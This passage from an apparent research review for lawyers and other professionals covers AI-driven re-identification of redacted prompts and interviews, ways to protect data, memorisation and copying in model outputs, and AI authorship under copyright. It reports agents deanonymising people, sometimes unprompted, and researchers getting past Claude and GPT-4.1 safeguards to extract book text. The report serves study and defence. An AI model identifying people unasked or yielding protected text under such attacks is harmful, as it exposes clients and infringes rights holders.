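Finding every name would not solve the whole problem. Suppose the lawyer's memo never names the client, but says that the client lives in a town of 50,000 people, works as a vet, is between 45 and 59, and got divorced last year. None of these facts identifies anyone alone. Assume that 1 in 1,000 people is a vet, a fifth of people are in that age band, and 1 in 50 got divorced last year. The expected number of people in the town who fit all of this is:

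50,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/5 × 1/50 = 0.2

The town has about 50 vets, and ten of them are in the age band. Multiplying those ten by the 1-in-50 share who got divorced gives 0.2. Since the client certainly fits the description, 0.2 is best read as the expected number of *other* people who do. If matches occur at random, the chance that nobody else fits is about 82% (e^−0.2), so the client is probably the only match.

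The calculation assumes that the facts are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't change the probability of the others. This is never exactly true. No children are vets, so the age band might cover a third of vets but only a fifth of the town, which raises the expected number of others to 0.33. Some facts are much more closely related. If the event were an injury caused by an animal, it might have happened to half of all vets, and about eight others would fit.

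A description can fit only one person without revealing who that person is. A neighbour might recognise the vet at once, while someone at the provider would have to find out which local vets had recently divorced. But when records are available, a few facts can be enough to identify someone. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites an estimate from 2000 that ZIP code, sex and date of birth together single out about 87% of Americans.

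Generalising a detail helps because more people then match the description. If the lawyer replaces the town with a county of 500,000 people, the expected number of other matches rises to two, and the chance that the client is the only match falls to about 14%.

### Attacks on redacted interviews

Re-identifying someone used to take time and skill, because a person had to notice useful clues and search for each one. AI agents, models that can use tools such as web search, can now do much of this work. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), agents identified 79.2% of people from sparse film-rating records, while an older matching method identified 56.0%. The agents sometimes linked text to a person during an ordinary task, without being asked to identify anyone.

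Much of the evidence on professionals comes from 1,250 interviews about AI at work that Anthropic published in December 2025 with some details redacted. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. An AI agent found the publication for six of these. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. The scientists had described their projects in enough detail to be identified. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of the interviews and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

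A second study, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), identified nine of 33 scientists from the same collection. Scientists are easy targets because they publish their work under their own names. When Wen and Li searched all 1,250 interviews, most of them with people in other jobs, they could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4%.

Nobody knows for certain who gave those interviews, so Wen and Li also created 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to public pages about themselves. The best AI agents identified 47% to 48% of these people. Some models identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

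The researchers then tested redaction on 143 interviews that at least one agent had solved. The figures below are averages across 12 set-ups, including weak ones.

| Version of the interview | People identified |
|---|---|
| Original | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks the names | 62.0% |
| Presidio masks the names and a model rewords the text | 45.9% |
| A model replaces identifying facts with false ones | 34.2% |

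After Presidio masked the names, at least one agent still identified the person in 85.3% of these interviews. The sample included only interviews in which at least one agent had identified the person before masking, so this figure doesn't apply to redacted text in general. Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters, and most of the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a role combined with a project and a length of time.

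False facts gave more protection, but some agents detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person. Wen and Li got almost the same protection (35.1%) by training a small model to find and remove the revealing phrases, without adding anything false. A lawyer who needs accurate advice would probably prefer that method.

Another approach is to have a model rewrite the whole text. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tried this on 53 of the Anthropic interviews that agents could already identify. After Presidio redacted them, agents still identified between 26 and 40, depending on the model. A simple instruction to rewrite the text anonymously reduced this to between 11 and 18. A more detailed instruction, which also listed what to preserve, did worse, and agents identified between 23 and 33.

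The team's own method uses an AI model with web search to find risky details, then rewrites only those passages. After the rewriting, agents identified at most seven of the 53 interviews. The rewritten texts kept 72% to 76% of the useful information, compared with 96% for Presidio. Open models small enough to run locally did as well as GPT-4.1, although the researchers ran them through an online service. A professional would need a local version, because asking ChatGPT to anonymise a client's file gives OpenAI the original. The web searches could also reveal details from the file.

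These experiments probably overstate the risk for most clients, because the agents were trying to identify people with a substantial public presence. A therapist's client may have left no trace online of the problems they discuss. But if a prompt is disclosed in a lawsuit, the opposing party may recognise the client without any search, as an ex-husband would if the prompt described his own divorce.

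### Eight techniques on four kinds of prompt

Agyemang and colleagues compared redaction with seven other ways of protecting a prompt:

- **Local use:** a model on the user's own computer answers.
- **Rewording:** a local model rewrites the prompt to remove identifying details.
- **Random noise:** a program swaps some words for similar ones.
- **Sealed hardware:** the model runs in a protected part of a remote computer that its operator can't normally read.
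- **Split processing:** the user's computer runs the first part of the model and sends on only the intermediate numbers.
- **Homomorphic encryption:** the remote computer calculates on encrypted text without decrypting it.
- **Multi-party computation:** several servers each receive a meaningless share of the text.

The last four methods are not yet practical for most professionals. Calculating on encrypted text, for example, is at least 10,000 times slower than normal for all but small models. The researchers only simulated the last three methods and did not run a full model in sealed hardware, so they have real results only for redaction, local use, rewording and noise, and noise added little benefit.

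The test used 1,300 invented prompts with 4,014 marked details. The table shows the share of those details that left the computer in whole or in part. "Local first" means that a small local model answers the prompts it classifies as simple and sends the others to the provider unchanged.

| Kind of prompt | Redaction | Redaction and rewording | Local first | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details in ordinary text | 15.3% | 13.9% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
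| Passwords and access keys | 31.8% | 31.6% | 24.2% | 6.4% |
| Company code | 58.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% | 31.3% |
| People described but not named | 95.0% | 94.1% | 46.8% | 43.6% |

Most of the improvement in the last column comes from using a local model. The researchers count any prompt that stays on the computer as fully protected, and 94% of the prompts with personal details stayed there. They didn't check the quality of the local model's answers to those prompts. The 0.6% therefore doesn't mean that redaction and rewording can make an ordinary prompt almost perfectly safe to send.

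The prompts most like the lawyer's memo describe people without naming them, such as a chief financial officer whose wife works at a competitor. The percentages in the row for these prompts are rough, because the researchers counted any matching run of four characters as a partial leak, even if it came from a common word. They therefore also used a small AI model to check whether 20 of these texts still identified the same person or organisation. The model classified 95% as still identifying them after redaction and 100% after rewording.

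However, the judge also answered yes for only 95% of the unredacted texts, so it made mistakes, and the gap between 95% and 100% is a single text. The test suggests that neither method helped much, but it can't show that rewording makes matters worse. The user may be asking about the wife's job at the competitor, and a rewording that removed it would then spoil the question.

### Secrets that are not names

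*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tests whether models can also remove secrets such as prices and plans. It uses 514 real texts, mostly e-mails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State. The researchers broke the texts into 8,053 facts and wrote 187 confidentiality policies, such as one that protects negotiation terms. A model must remove the facts that a policy protects and leave the others.

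In one of the e-mails, a man asks for help financing a block of 134 apartments. Deleting his name would do little to protect the deal, because the size of the project, its location and the closing date for the land would remain.

Eleven models each used two methods to remove protected facts from text. Masking sensitive words and phrases removed only 36% to 52% of the protected facts and kept 73% to 85% of the harmless ones. Rewriting the text twice removed more of both. With rewriting, GPT-5-mini removed the most protected facts, 80.9%, but kept only 37.6% of the harmless ones. It still left in roughly a fifth of the protected facts, which is too many for a client with a trade secret. Claude Sonnet 4 removed 68.5% of the protected facts and kept 55.8% of the harmless ones.

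All eleven models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The results may also be slightly too pessimistic, because the AI model that judged which facts someone could still infer may have memorized the well-known Enron e-mails during training. Losing harmless facts matters less when the user needs only some of them, for example to get a polite reply to the e-mail about the apartments.

Redacting a conversation piece by piece is harder than redacting a finished document. One small model removed 55.2% of the protected facts when Jeon and colleagues gave it each text in pieces, and 64.1% when they gave it the whole text. In a long chat, an early message can seem harmless until a later one explains what it refers to, and by then the provider has already received the early message.

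### Hiding who sent the prompt

Some services try to hide the user instead of the client by passing prompts to the provider without the user's name, account or internet address. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a provider could still recognise someone by comparing the anonymous prompts with conversations from that person's earlier, identified account.

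The researchers used real conversations from two public collections, one from software developers and the other from WildChat. They converted each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looked for the closest match among the known users. They set the method to wrongly recognise no more than 10% of people with no earlier account.

Under that limit, the method linked at least one conversation to the right person for 50% to 75% of about 30 developers, and for up to about 10% of the WildChat users, who numbered between 500 and 1,500 depending on the test. Random guessing reached at most 5% for the developers and 1% for the WildChat users. Developers are probably easier to recognise because they keep returning to the same project, and the same might be true of a lawyer who works on one case for months. The 50% to 75% is only a rough guide because the group of developers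 was small.

Replacing names with placeholders and making the writing style more uniform barely reduced the success rate of attempts to identify users. One reason is that a single recognisable conversation is enough to identify the user, however well the others are disguised.

Recognising the user removes part of the client's protection, even though it doesn't directly reveal who the client is. A memo about an unnamed vet is much easier to trace once someone knows which small-town lawyer sent it.

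### Warnings before a prompt goes out

All these methods depend on people remembering to use them. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) built an imitation of ChatGPT with a panel that appears when someone tries to send names, addresses, phone numbers or similar details. The panel offers to replace each one with a label, a vaguer description or a false value.

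Ten computer science students used the chatbot without the panel and then, one to four days later, with it. Their tasks included drafting e-mails and searching contracts that contained personal details. All ten had earlier written that people could protect themselves by leaving out sensitive information. In the first session, however, eight showed no sign of thinking about privacy, and they disclosed most of the details. In the second, participants withheld or disguised most of the details.

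The results suggest that a well-timed reminder can help more than general knowledge. But the participants were students working with made-up documents, not professionals who have real clients and could lose their licence. The panel also always came second, so some of the improvement may be due to practice.

Three students at first assumed that the panel had already disguised the details when it had only listed them, a mistake that could lead a professional to send a client's name by accident. Two found the repeated warnings tedious when they didn't consider the information sensitive. Since the panel searched only for certain kinds of detail, it would not have flagged anything in the memo on the divorced vet.

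### Running a model on one's own computer

With a local model, users don't have to decide what to remove, because the whole prompt stays on their computer. No outside provider can store it, train on it, let staff read it or hand it over to a court. This protects the deal terms and the unnamed vet as well as names and numbers. For some material, a local model may be the only way to use AI. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* notes that data agreements and hospital policies often forbid sending clinical notes to an outside service.

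The computer still needs protection, since a thief or hacker could find the files there. A court can still order the lawyer to hand over documents. A local model with web search switched on may also put client details into its search queries.

The equipment is affordable for many professionals. Beskorovainyi ran two recent open models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, on one Apple computer with 24 GB of memory. The versions had 9 and 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. There is no charge per prompt, but someone has to install and update the software, which may be a bigger obstacle for a therapist in private practice than for a hospital.

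The main drawback is lower answer quality. Agyemang and colleagues used a local model with only 3 billion parameters, which they say can't match the best online models on complex tasks. The model classified only 38% of the prompts with company code as simple enough for it to answer. Redaction took less than 30 milliseconds per prompt, while sorting or rewording prompts with the local model took about two seconds.

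Larger open models can be very capable. In Wen and Li's experiment, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash were among the five best at identifying people. But a model that performs as well as the leading online ones may need much more expensive hardware than a single office computer. None of these studies compared a local model with a leading online one on real legal or clinical work, so it is unclear how much quality a lawyer or doctor would lose by using a local model.

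Professionals can also combine the two methods by using a local model to redact prompts for a stronger online one. This seems promising, because removing details is easier than giving good advice. In the RedacBench test, an open model with 4 billion parameters removed 75.8% of the protected facts, nearly as many as GPT-5. But like the larger models, it also removed many harmless facts, keeping only 44.4% of them.

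### When the question depends on the detail

Many lawyers and doctors would object that redaction removes the facts they need advice on. A deadline depends on dates, the applicable law depends on the place, and a diagnosis may depend on the patient's age or job.

Automatic redaction can remove medically relevant facts. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) show software redacting a doctor's description of a woman with facial pain. The software replaced her surname, as intended, but it also classed "54-year-old" as a date and removed it. Some causes of facial pain are much more common in older people, so a model that received the redacted version could give worse advice without anyone noticing why.

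Tests of answer quality give mixed results. Deußer and colleagues replaced names and other identifying details with numbered placeholders in 11 standard tests for AI models. Scores usually fell by less than five percentage points on school science, common sense and following instructions. But they fell by 22 to 47 points on a test of finding answers in supplied documents, which is close to what a lawyer does with a case file. Telling GPT-4o mini that the text was anonymised didn't help. The study used models that are now old.

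Agyemang and colleagues had an AI judge compare answers to original and redacted prompts, and it picked the answers to the originals 75% to 80% of the time. This is weak evidence, because small models wrote and judged the answers and no comparison used more than 50 prompts. The test also didn't measure how much better the chosen answers were. A letter addressed to the client by name may seem better than one addressed to PERSON_1, but restoring the name would fix that.

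Rewording a prompt can change the answer even when the medical facts stay the same. *Green Shielding* (2026) reports that when researchers reworded patients' questions in neutral language, models suggested more plausible diagnoses overall but missed more of the likely and the dangerous ones. The researchers weren't removing identifying details, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that doctors should be careful about letting software reword a patient's questions.

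Saha and colleagues offer the best evidence on the other side. They trained models to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The strongest model scored 0.86 out of 1 on the original texts and between 0.84 and 0.86 after redaction, although the average case contained 86 names, dates and places. Redaction also made little difference when models classified what doctors were trying to do in conversations with patients. But sorting texts into categories is much easier than giving advice. A model can recognise a human rights violation without knowing the date, but it can't tell a lawyer whether it is too late to appeal without the date or at least the number of days that have passed.

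Which details a user can remove from a prompt therefore depends on the question. The instructions for redacting court documents in *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) are to keep the names of laws and conventions, except where the jurisdiction or location could reveal who is involved. A lawyer can judge the memo on the divorced vet in a similar way. If the question is how to divide a pension, the age and the divorce matter but the occupation may not. Removing only the occupation raises the expected number of other people who fit the description from 0.2 to 200. If the question is whether a disciplinary case could end the client's career as a vet, the occupation has to stay, but the lawyer can replace the town with the country. In a country of 50 million people, about 200 other people would also be expected to fit that description.

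Sometimes a question can't be asked without the identifying detail. A doctor who asks about a very rare disease has to name it, and the disease alone may identify the patient. In such cases, Agyemang and colleagues recommend using a local model or sealed hardware, or not sending the prompt if neither is good enough.

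## Whether outputs copy protected work, and who owns them

Redaction limits what a professional sends to a provider, but it doesn't prevent a guide, block of code or logo made with AI from reproducing work that someone else owns. The output may also have no owner, which is a problem for someone who has already sold it. Researchers have measured how often outputs copy existing text, code and images, and courts have begun to rule on who owns an output and who is liable when it copies protected work.

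### Why a model repeats some passages

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one. Training on a passage once usually makes its sequence of words only slightly more probable. But if a passage appears thousands of times in the training data, as a famous opening line or a standard software licence does, the model can memorise it, which means that one continuation becomes far more probable than all the others.

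Distinctive wording also makes copying more likely. Many different sentences can follow "Thank you for your letter", so the model spreads its probabilities across them, but "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, of number four" is almost always followed by the rest of the first sentence of *Harry Potter*. A distinctive passage that appeared only once in the training data is still unlikely to be reproduced word for word, so the risk is greatest for material that is both distinctive and widely copied. *DevLicOps* (Sharma, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a guide to licensing risks in AI-generated code, lists duplicates in the training data, larger models and longer prompts among the causes of copying.

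Small differences in probability matter a great deal over a long passage. If each next word has a 99% chance of matching the original, 37 words in a row have about a 69% chance of matching (0.99³⁷). At 90% per word the chance falls to 2%, and at 50% to less than one in 100 billion. This is why researchers look for long matches. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum for evidence of memorisation as about 37 words, because coincidence can't reasonably explain a match that long.

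Cooper also distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which is getting the model to reproduce what it has memorised. A model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it in response to ordinary prompts.

### Ordinary requests and deliberate extraction

Most professionals want a model to write something new. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested models on everyday tasks, such as writing a tutorial or a travel blog post, and searched a large copy of the web for text that matched their output for at least 50 characters, or roughly nine words. On average, 8% to 15% of the output fell within such a match. Many of the matches were stock phrases that nobody owns.

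Long copies were rare. About 2.5% of the texts contained a match of 100 characters, and about one in 10,000 contained a match of 1,000. Explanatory texts had three to ten times as much overlap as creative ones, so someone who uses AI to write a software manual has more reason to check for copied passages than someone who uses it to write a short story. Asking for creativity reduced the average overlap but didn't prevent occasional long copies.

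The models' writing overlapped with text on the web more than people's writing did on the same kinds of task, except for some film reviewers who had evidently plagiarised. Memorisation seems to be part of the reason. When the models wrote news articles, the overlap was almost twice as high for events before the end of their training data as for later ones. The models date from 2024, so the exact percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

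Deliberate extraction can recover far more. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book nearly word for word, compared with 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. The researchers had to get past safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in Gemini or Grok.

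These were the best results for each model, and the settings differed too much to use them to rank the models. The team tried eleven books that are still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. They mainly chose books that an openly available model was already known to have memorised heavily. The results show that a commercial model can contain almost an entire book, but they provide little evidence about the risk of a lawyer or journalist receiving a page of one by accident.

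*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that models reproduced as much as 85–90% of some books after extra training. Cooper, who also worked on the study by Ahmed and colleagues, argues that this measurement is invalid. It counts any run of five matching words and combines the matches from 100 attempts at every passage. The prompts included detailed summaries, so a model could have rebuilt many short phrases from the names and events in them. The study also lacks a test on books that the models couldn't have seen in training, which would show how many matches arise without memorisation.

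These objections seem strong enough to set aside the 85% to 90% figure. They don't apply to the study's longest single passages, which Cooper accepts as genuine. One of these is about 460 words long. Cooper published the criticism because people involved in or considering copyright lawsuits wanted to cite the study as evidence.

Searching for exact matches can also miss copies. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes works that researchers can't extract word for word but a model can still reproduce with small changes. A search for an exact sentence may therefore find nothing even when the whole paragraph closely follows someone else's.

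### Copyleft code

Some open-source licences are copyleft, which means anyone who distributes software derived from the code must release it under the same licence. A company that sells software but keeps its source code secret could therefore have to choose between publishing that code and removing the copied part.

Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, tested how often ChatGPT produces such code. They took 7,347 methods (short, self-contained pieces of a program) from popular copyleft Java projects. For each method, they gave GPT-4 Turbo the first line and a description, asked five times for the rest, and compared the answers with the original.

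The comparison used JPlag, a plagiarism detector that breaks code into tokens, or basic elements, and measures what proportion of them match. This makes it hard to hide a copy by changing the layout. Two methods of equal length score 0.7 if 70% of their tokens match. The researchers read a selection of answers and found that most scoring above 0.7 looked suspicious and few scoring below it did.

| What ChatGPT received | Average score of the five answers above 0.7 | At least one answer above 0.7 |
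|---|---|---|
| First line and description | 1.48% of methods | 3.35% of methods |
| The same, plus the rest of the class | 9.73% of methods | 19.50% of methods |

Including the rest of the class, the larger unit of code that contains the method, made copying about six times as common, but in this experiment that code came from the copyleft project itself. Developers working on their own product would not normally supply it. Those working on the copyleft project would, but the licence already allows them to use it. The higher figures mostly apply to someone who has already accepted copied code, perhaps without knowing it, and keeps asking for more code. Colombo and colleagues warn that copied code could build up in this way.

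A high score also doesn't prove that the model copied that particular project. One of the closest matches was a solution to a well-known programming puzzle, and many people have published similar ones. There may be only a few sensible ways to write a short piece of code, and copyright doesn't protect an idea that people can express in only one way.

The researchers also told ChatGPT not to copy any known implementation. This made no significant difference, so developers can't rely on it. The model is old and the study covered only Java, but later models have the same problem because they don't keep a record of where each line came from.

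### Images and logos

An AI-generated image can resemble a protected work even if the user never mentioned that work. For example, *AMCR* (2025) notes that a request for a plumber in a red hat may produce Nintendo's Mario.

In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) tested 14 image models in March 2026, using 1,809 prompts about 201 celebrities, fictional characters and company logos. The team works for Sony, which has an interest in the subject because it owns many films and games. When a prompt described a celebrity, character or logo without naming it, the models produced something recognisable in 27% to 28% of attempts and refused in 7% to 8%.

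A designer who asks for an original logo faces a lower risk than this, because the test descriptions were written to fit a particular character, person or brand. The software that judged the images was also right only 68% of the time in a separate test, and it tended to flag protected material where there was none. But the results are still worrying for designers because, on average, the models refused logos least often and reproduced them most often. They also produced famous subjects 1.7 times as often as obscure ones, as one would expect if repetition in the training data matters.

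A logo can be recognisably similar to another without infringing. Logos mainly fall under trade mark law, which protects the signs customers use to tell businesses apart. A court would consider whether customers might confuse the two logos, as well as whether they look alike.

### Who owns an output

Copyright in the United States requires a human author. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) applied this rule to generative AI. It concluded that AI can assist an author without affecting copyright, but that material made purely by AI has none. It also concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone did not give the user enough control over the result to be its author.

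The Office illustrated this with a picture of a cat. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the prompt left out the cat's breed, size, pose and expression, and the system supplied them all, along with a stray human hand. The Office also rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times makes the user an author.

People can still own what they add. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), this applies when their own work remains visible in the output or when they creatively arrange or modify the output. The copyright covers only the human contribution, not the AI-generated material, as The TMCA, a legal site, explains. A larger human work also keeps its copyright when it includes AI-generated parts. The report's example, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's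 *Copyright Office Report on Authorship & AI (PDF)* (2025), is a film that has copyright even if its AI special effects on their own do not.

The human contribution to a work has to be distinguishable from the AI-generated material. An applicant named Sahni used an AI tool to turn an original photograph into a new image. The Copyright Office's Review Board refused to register the new image because it couldn't tell what came from the photograph and what came from the tool, according to Skadden's *Copyright Office Publishes Report on Copyrightability of AI-Generated Materials* (2025).

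Courts have so far settled only the easiest case, in which an AI system is named as the author. Stephen Thaler tried to register an image this way and lost, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 without giving reasons. According to AI Law Wiki's *News Supreme Court Denies Review Thaler v Perlmutter 2026*, the US government had argued that the case was unusually narrow because Thaler had denied making any creative contribution. Professionals who prompt, select and edit are in a different position, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that neither the Copyright Office nor the courts have clearly defined how much human work copyright requires.

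*Allen v. Perlmutter* may help to draw the line between human and machine authorship. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make a Midjourney image that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. According to the legal news site Mondaq, he compares the process to photography, in which the camera records the image but the photographer is the author. In its brief, the U.S. Copyright Office (2026) replied that the image from Midjourney was "machine-made" and that Allen had only "modestly revised" it in Photoshop. The Office would let him register his own edits if he gave up any claim to the rest. He was still waiting for a ruling in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

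Photographers choose the subject, angle and moment that appear in the picture, while many of the visible choices in Allen's image came from the software. The comparison with photography still has some force, because photographers don't control every detail either. The Office's conclusion also depends on the technology of early 2025. If newer systems follow detailed instructions much more faithfully, writing a long, precise prompt may come closer to authorship.

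In February 2026, Munich's local court ruled on three logos that a man had made with AI and that an acquaintance had copied onto his own website (AG München, *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen*, 2026). The judge accepted that, under German law, prompts could make someone an author if their creative elements dominate the output, but found that none of the three logos met this standard.

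One logo came from a two-line request. For another, the man wrote and tested a 1,700-character prompt, but most of it was general, and it let the system add colours "if you deem them a good fit". The judge compared it to a written brief for a human designer. For the third logo, the man chose one of four suggestions and then asked for a series of changes, such as more delicate hands. The judge considered these changes mostly technical and held that choosing from several suggestions isn't enough on its own.

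The time and money he had spent made no difference, because copyright protects creative choices, not effort, and he had to prove that he had made such choices. The court was a low-level one whose rulings don't bind other courts, and the two men knew each other and had debated the question beforehand. But Hogan Lovells' *Copyrightability of AI-generated logos (District Court Munich)* describes the approach as the prevailing one in German legal writing. The Munich judge and the US Copyright Office would probably agree about most AI-generated logos.

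### Who has been liable for a copy

Lawsuits over outputs have mainly targeted providers. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court ruled for a music rights society in a dispute over song lyrics, finding that both the outputs and the text memorised in the model could be infringing copies. OpenAI had appealed by January 2026, when Ahmed and colleagues described the case. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that Britain's High Court held Stability AI liable for trade mark infringement in images its model produced.

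No US or European court seems to have held a user liable because an AI output unexpectedly copied someone else's work. This is limited reassurance, since private settlements leave no judgment and few copyright owners would know that an infringing picture came from an AI system.

Users can face lawsuits. A freelance artist sued Hachette, claiming that the publisher had used AI to make book covers derived from his artwork. A New York judge dismissed the claims because the artist had not shown that the covers were substantially similar to his art, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. The judge based the decision on the pictures themselves, so it doesn't suggest that using AI protects a publisher. The case may not be over, as the headline indicates.

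In another US case, a defendant who had copied a human-made work argued that AI could have created the same thing. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the judge rejected this argument and ruled for the owner, Vedros, without a trial. The case did not involve accidental copying by AI, but it rules out one excuse that a professional might try.

A user who didn't knowingly copy would have a better argument than one who did, because copyright allows two people to create the same thing independently. A designer, for example, may never have seen the picture that an output resembles. However, the model may have trained on that picture, and it is unclear whether this counts against a user who didn't know. Ignorance doesn't generally prevent liability for infringement.

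### What the training cases leave open

In the two leading US cases on training, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judges found that training a language model can be fair use, with limits. One limit concerns how the company obtained the works. Mills reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle after a judge found that it had stored more than seven million pirated books. The settlement binds only the parties, so it doesn't decide the law for other providers.

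Neither ruling establishes whether a particular output is safe to use. Ahmed and colleagues point out that both judges noted the lack of compelling evidence that the models could reproduce the authors' books. Given such evidence, a court could rule differently.

The judge in *Kadrey* also suggested that AI-generated works could harm authors by flooding the market, even without copying any particular book, but found that the plaintiffs hadn't proved it. Law360's *IP Notebook* still described this theory as unsettled in September 2026. If courts accept it, it would first affect providers, who might have to pay for licences, raise prices or withdraw models. It wouldn't by itself make a customer's earlier outputs infringing.

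The German ruling could affect some users more directly. If a model itself contains an infringing copy, a law firm that downloads an open model to protect client data may be storing that copy on its own computer. The court ruled only on OpenAI, so this consequence has not been established.

Many artists object that using the tools is unfair to the people whose work trained them, and none of these cases resolves that question.

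### Indemnities, filters and licence checks

OpenAI offers API customers an indemnity, which is protection against infringement claims, and other large providers offer similar terms to paying customers. Sharma and colleagues read the terms of several coding assistants and found so many exceptions that they advise most firms to assume they have no protection.

Almost all the indemnities reviewed excluded output that the customer had modified or combined with another company's products, and developers routinely do both. Customers can also lose coverage by switching off the provider's filters or training a model further. If the infringement comes from something in the customer's prompt, the customer may have to compensate the provider instead.

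The indemnity's exclusion for modified output conflicts with the rules on authorship, because a person has to change the output creatively to own the result, and those changes may end the indemnity. A company that wants both ownership and indemnity would need to negotiate the terms or keep the original output alongside the edited version to show where the disputed part came from, though the provider could still refuse to pay.

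Code-matching filters compare suggested code with public code and can block matches. They are easy to switch on, but they can't recognise private code and may miss copies with small changes. Sharma and colleagues add that people have bypassed such filters and that the filters can make suggestions more generic.

A licence check happens later, when a scanning program compares the code with a database of open-source projects and reports any matches, along with the licence for each. The developer can then follow the licence, replace the code or ask a lawyer. The most urgent matches are usually long ones from copyleft projects, because a few lines of purely functional code are unlikely to cause trouble. Permissive licences, such as MIT, don't require a company to publish its own code, but they usually require it to keep the original author's copyright notice.

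In 2024, a Paris appeal court ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay more than €900,000 for breaching a copyleft licence. The case didn't concern AI, but a company that ships copied code has the same obligations whether a person or a model supplied it.

Some models are trained only on code with permissive licences, which reduces the copyleft risk. Sharma and colleagues suggest using one of these models to replace code that a scan has flagged. They also recommend labelling AI-generated code for review.

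### A logo and a promise of exclusive ownership

Suppose a furniture maker pays a freelance designer for a logo. The designer asks an image generator for a chair growing out of an oak tree, picks one of 20 results, traces it in cleaner lines and draws a border of leaves and woodworking tools by hand. In the contract, the designer has promised that the logo is original, infringes nobody's rights and will belong exclusively to the client.

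| Promise | Why it may fail | What helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive ownership | Nobody may own the tree-shaped chair | Creative human changes, with records of them |
| Original work | The client may take this to mean that a person drew all of it, and other users may receive similar images | A contract that defines "original" |
| No infringement | The logo may resemble an existing brand or picture | Similarity and trade mark searches |

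The promise of exclusive ownership is the most likely to fail. Under the US Copyright Office's approach, the designer can claim the border and perhaps the way the border and chair fit together, but tracing the chair probably adds too little for the designer to claim the chair itself. If so, a rival furniture maker could remove the border and use the chair, much as the defendant in Munich was free to keep using the three logos.

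The client may still be able to stop the rival through trade mark law. These rights generally come from registration or use in business, and they don't require a human author. But they usually cover only similar goods and services, so a children's publisher might be free to put the same chair on a book cover. Trade mark rights therefore give the client much of what it probably wants, but they don't make the designer's promise true.

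Records of human changes support a copyright claim only if the changes are creative. The designer should keep the prompts, the original output, dated sketches and the layered design file to show who made each part. These records can also show how little the designer contributed. A judge in Munich quoted a man's own prompts to explain why he had no copyright.

The designer could use AI only for early ideas, or draw the chair first and then use AI to try out colours or textures. If the drawing remains clearly visible in the result, the designer has a good claim to copyright in that part. Very simple logos may not qualify for copyright even when a person draws them, so the designer should be careful about promising copyright in any logo.

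A designer's best protection against copying an existing brand is to search trade mark registers and run a reverse image search, which looks for similar pictures online. These searches take far less time than replacing a logo on a sign, a website and a van. They can't find unpublished work, and a clean result doesn't prove that a logo is safe. Delivering a logo despite finding a close match would be unwise, because knowing about the match could make a later infringement claim more serious and end any indemnity.

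An indemnity would do little here. It does not give the client ownership, and it normally protects the provider's customer, not the customer's own clients. The terms may also exclude trade mark claims and modified outputs, and tracing the chair and adding a border may count as modification. With a consumer account, the designer may have no indemnity at all. A code-matching filter would help only if the designer also used AI to write code for the client's website.

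The safest course is to change the contract before starting work. The designer can promise to transfer whatever rights exist in the logo, identify the parts made with AI, and list the searches they carried out. If the client insists on owning every element, the designer should draw the chair by hand.

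## Incidents and court rulings involving confidential data

Confidentiality disputes concern what a user put into a model, while copyright disputes usually concern the work its provider used to train it or what it produces. This section distinguishes three outcomes. Exposure means client data reached a person or company the client had not agreed to. Loss of legal protection means a court lets an opponent see or use the material. Proven harm means the client demonstrably suffered, for example by losing money or a lawsuit. The best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026 involve a lot of exposure and some loss of protection, but so far no proven harm to a professional's client.

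### Staff who uploaded files

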